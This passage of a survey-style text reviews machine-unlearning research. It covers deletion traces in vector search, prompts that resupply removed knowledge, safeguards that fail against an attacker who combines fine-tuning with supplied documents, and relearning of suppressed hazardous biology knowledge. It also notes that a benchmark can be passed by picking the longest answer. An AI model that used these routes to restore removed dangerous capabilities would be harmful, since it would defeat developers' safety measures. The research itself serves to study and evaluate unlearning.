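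Deletion seems to work when a database is searched through its normal interface. Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Echoes*, ran 270 trials across five database systems, and the deleted record never appeared among the top 40 results. They argue that a subtler trace remains, because the graph was built around the deleted record and still influences searches. After they deleted the top result for a query, the average embedding of the top five moved by a median of 0.15. In 53 of 54 comparisons, it moved further than it did after they deleted a similar record from outside the top five.

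But any search engine would do that. Deleting one of the top five records always lets a new one in, whereas deleting a lower-ranked record usually leaves the top five unchanged. In the paper's worked example, a search returns three vectors, (0.9, 0.2), (0.7, 0.4) and (0.8, 0.1). Someone deletes the first, (0.5, 0.6) takes its place, and the average moves by 0.19. A search engine that compares the query with every vector, and never held the deleted record, would return the same three vectors as the search after the deletion.

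Mukkuzhi and colleagues also report that rebuilding the whole index didn't remove the drift. A rebuild discards the old graph, so this suggests that ordinary replacement caused the drift. They reasonably say that nobody can observe, in a deployed system, an index that never contained the removed items, but they could have built one on their own machine.

### Putting the content back in the prompt

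A retriever can also supply the removed content as text. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that, because of this, even perfect unlearning is not enough to stop a model from doing something. Their term "ununlearning" means using the prompt to give a model knowledge that it lost or never had.

Shumailov's team argues that a removed concept can be rebuilt from parts it shares with other concepts. Suppose a model has learned that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big, striped and gallops. A developer removes "tiger". The model must keep "big" and "striped" to describe zebras, so a user can define a tiger in one sentence and the model can reason about tigers again. Removing the parts as well would damage permitted knowledge. The team therefore thinks developers must also filter the model's inputs and outputs. The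 argument covers dangerous or forbidden uses, not privacy.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested their models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The models trained on filtered data did well when they had the abstract.

A model that never learned the content can also use the passage, so R is about as high as O, and the capability hasn't returned in the sense of excess recovery. A high score for the unlearned model therefore isn't evidence about its features. Retrieval can still matter for safety. In BehnamGhader and colleagues' experiments, a safety classifier flagged 67% of Llama 3's answers to harmful requests as harmful when the prompt included ten retrieved passages. However, O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for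 the passage could also read it without the model's help.

Some methods stop a model from using removed content even when the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues found that Circuit Breaking, the relative of RMU used in the image experiments, made models bad at answering the biology questions even when the prompt contained the answer. Circuit Breaking and every other defence they tried failed when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstracts.

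Other researchers regard the same effect as a fault. Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, consider content that a developer may have to remove from the weights but that a user may properly paste into a prompt, such as a copyrighted chapter or the user's own records. They used six methods to unlearn TOFU authors from two language models, then asked about those authors with the answer supplied in the prompt. On the smaller model, Gemma-2B-IT, performance fell by 15.5% to 100%. The RMU version answered one question by repeating a meaningless syllable.

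A model retrained without the forgotten fact would presumably have read the answer from the prompt, so these methods removed more than retraining would have. Peng and colleagues fix this by adding a term to the usual objective. The term penalises the model when its predictions differ from the original model's on prompts that contain the forgotten fact. On Gemma, it raised RMU's score for answers with context from below 0.05 to 0.99 out of 1. Across the three methods they modified, scores for answers without context changed by only two or three points on average.

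The two groups want opposite behavior when a user supplies the removed material, and both can be right. A developer who removes weapons knowledge wants the model to remain unable to help when someone supplies a paper on the subject, whereas a novelist who pastes in a chapter wants help with it. Repairing a model so that it handles forgotten facts just as the original did may also preserve features that make those facts easier to relearn, so the repaired model needs a relearning test as well as direct questions.

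When a system can look things up itself, evaluators also have to decide which text counts as output. In *K-Bench*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) placed invented personal details in a model's weights, its prompt or a searchable store, and ran the model as an agent that reasons, calls tools and then answers. They counted a leak if a detail appeared anywhere in the record of the run, including the reasoning and the results of tool calls. With the details in the prompt or the store, the agent leaked them on 22 to 86% of queries. In these cases, tests that question the model alone detected no leak, because its weights had never held the details.

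In one case, a filter removed a man's date of birth from the final answer, but the date remained in the result the database returned. The leak matters if other people or programs can read the logs, but it is a failure to delete a database entry and doesn't involve the model's features. The results for details stored in the weights are more relevant to unlearning. None of twenty published methods demonstrably removed those details, and the best-ranked method varied by base model.

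### Rankers that unlearn a match

Some search systems use a neural ranker, which gives each pair of query and document a relevance score. *Neural Corrective Machine Unranking* (Hou, Finke and Cosma, 2024) describes CuRD, a method for making a ranker forget chosen pairs. CuRD starts from the original ranker and lowers the score of each forgotten pair to a chosen point among the scores of irrelevant documents for that query. If those documents score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the developer chooses the median, the forgotten document's target is 3. CuRD also trains the ranker to give a substitute document the forgotten document's old score, so that users don't notice a gap in the results.

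CuRD weakens a learned link between a query and a document but leaves the document in the collection. It outperformed seven other methods at forgetting and correction on four rankers, with forget sets of 1 to 20% of the training data.

All of CuRD's targets are output scores, however. Dolgova and colleagues showed that two models can agree on every output and still diverge after one training step, so a search company that kept training the ranker on new queries might restore the old link. A direct test would give a CuRD ranker and a retrained ranker the same extra training, then compare them.

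### Models that keep facts in a database

A more radical approach keeps facts out of the weights from the start. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to look facts up in a database. They marked facts in Wikipedia text, such as Napoleon's date of birth, and stored 54.6 million of them, each as an entity, a relation and a value. The model learns to write the lookup, but the training loss excludes the returned value, so training doesn't directly reward the model for memorising it. To unlearn a fact, the developer deletes its entry.

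Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, tested whether a model could still give facts deleted from its database. They asked each question with the database intact, with the fact and its known aliases deleted, and with the fact deleted and lookups switched off. Across 12,228 deletions, with lookups switched off, the model gave the deleted answer 0.11% of the time.

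The model recovered more deleted facts with lookups on. The table shows the share of deleted facts that the model still answered correctly by either route. The team built each database, except the released one, to test a particular weakness.

| Database | Correct after deletion |
|---|---|
| Released with the model | 0.7% |
| One entry per fact | 3.7% |
| Facts stored only under aliases | 6.2% |
| Extra entries with the same subject but a different answer | 7.2% |
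| Extra entries that lead to the same answer | 13.6% |

In the worst case, someone might delete the entry for the capital of the United States while a neighbouring entry still gives Washington, D.C. as the seat of its government, and the model answers correctly from that entry. Accuracy on that kind of database fell only from about 33% to 14%, compared with about 46% to 1% on the released one. The problem is finding every version of a fact, and it resembles the inference from related facts that Fazel and colleagues saw in a knowledge graph.

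The 0.11% figure is encouraging, but it probably understates how much factual information the weights contain. The model was trained with lookups throughout, so when they are turned off it may fail to output a fact that its features encode. Probing its layers would be more informative, as would a short relearning test that compares it with a model never trained on the fact.

*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a newer version, replaces the written lookup with the model's hidden state and stores each fact as text indexed by such a vector. Its Wikipedia database has about 240 million entries. Deletion may be harder because entries no longer have a clear entity and relation to search by, and one fact can be stored under many vectors. But each entry records its source document, which helps with requests to delete everything that came from one text.

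Either design is attractive when a team reuses only the weights, because most of the facts stay behind in the database. A team that also copies the database will keep entries deleted from the original until it deletes them from its own copy.

### A published family of filtered models

Researchers can tell whether a public derivative has regained a removed capability only if they know what its maker added. If a hobbyist trains an image model on new pictures and it then draws a subject that was filtered out of its original training data, the new pictures are the most likely source. Suriyakumar and colleagues could rule out that source for erased celebrities only because they chose the new pictures themselves.

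O'Brien and colleagues published language models that allow a similar comparison. All have 6.9 billion parameters and the same design. One was trained on unfiltered text and others on filtered text, with the strictest filter removing about 8% of the pretraining documents. The team also released versions with Circuit Breaking adapters, which are added after training to suppress the knowledge that the filters target.

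They then continued training on WikiText, a set of ordinary Wikipedia articles, as a company adapting the model to its own documents might do. The suppressed knowledge quickly returned in the unfiltered model with Circuit Breaking, while the filtered models' scores did not change. Both received the same articles, so the new text can't explain the difference, and the capability must have survived in the unfiltered model's weights under the adapter. This experiment is about as close as the evidence gets to the veterinary team's situation, and it has a proper reference and models that anyone can download.

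The same work gives a reason to be cautious about scores from other derivatives. On the WMDP biology questions, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. A derivative whose score rises from the unlearned Zephyr's 31% to 46% may therefore have learned a test-taking habit and no biology. O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone, and on another set they scored each answer without showing the model the alternatives.

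### Correcting a model that others have copied

When a developer corrects a base model, the systems already built from it mostly stay as they were. The International AI Safety Report, which O'Brien and colleagues quote, notes that nobody can roll back all existing copies of a model once its weights are public. What a correction changes depends on the route of reuse:

| Existing derivative | Effect of correcting the base model | What its owner has to do |
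|---|---|---|
| Adapter in a separate file | Applies once the user loads the corrected base | Test the combination |
| Fine-tuned or merged copy | None | Unlearn the copy or rebuild it |
| Distilled student | None | Distil again from a corrected teacher |
| Search index | None | Embed the documents again and delete old vectors |

Adapters are the easiest case because the corrected base model already includes the unlearning edit. For fine-tuned copies, a developer could in principle publish the edit itself, and owners could add it to their weights. This would need testing, because an edit made for one model may not work on a descendant that has changed a lot.

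Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Fishers Harvest Parallel Unlearning in Inherited Model Networks*, propose a method for removing data from a group of related models at once. The method represents the models as a graph, with an arrow from each model to those that inherit from it. When someone asks for data to be removed, the method finds the models trained on it and follows the arrows to every descendant.

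Unlearning each generation in turn would be slow, so the method, FIUn, can update all descendants at the same time. It uses Fisher information, which measures how strongly a small change in a weight affects a model's predictions, to calculate how much each weight in the first affected model matters for the data to be removed. For each descendant, it compares that importance with the weight's importance to the descendant itself, and scales down the weights that matter most for the removed data. If a model inherited from several affected parents, FIUn first merges their importance scores.

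Removing one class of data cut accuracy on that class to 0%, while accuracy on the rest averaged 94.5%. When several classes were removed, accuracy on them fell to 1.1% and accuracy on the rest was 84.8%. FIUn was 99% faster than the alternatives.

But 0% accuracy measures only a model's outputs. SSD, which weakens weights in much the same way, also reached 0% in the tests by Yong and colleagues, yet a new head could still recover a good deal of what had been removed. FIUn's descendants would need to be tested with a new head too before anyone could call the class erased. The weight-by-weight comparison would also be hard to apply to a distilled student with a different architecture, since its weights don't correspond to the teacher's.

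Liu and colleagues assume a trusted network in which every participant follows the procedure. That may hold inside one company or in a group that trains a model together, but it does not fit a public model library well, because the developer may not know who has made a copy. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and the team cites such rules as a reason for unlearning. A developer who receives an erasure request can correct its own model the same day, but every merged copy on someone else's computer will keep the data until its owner acts.
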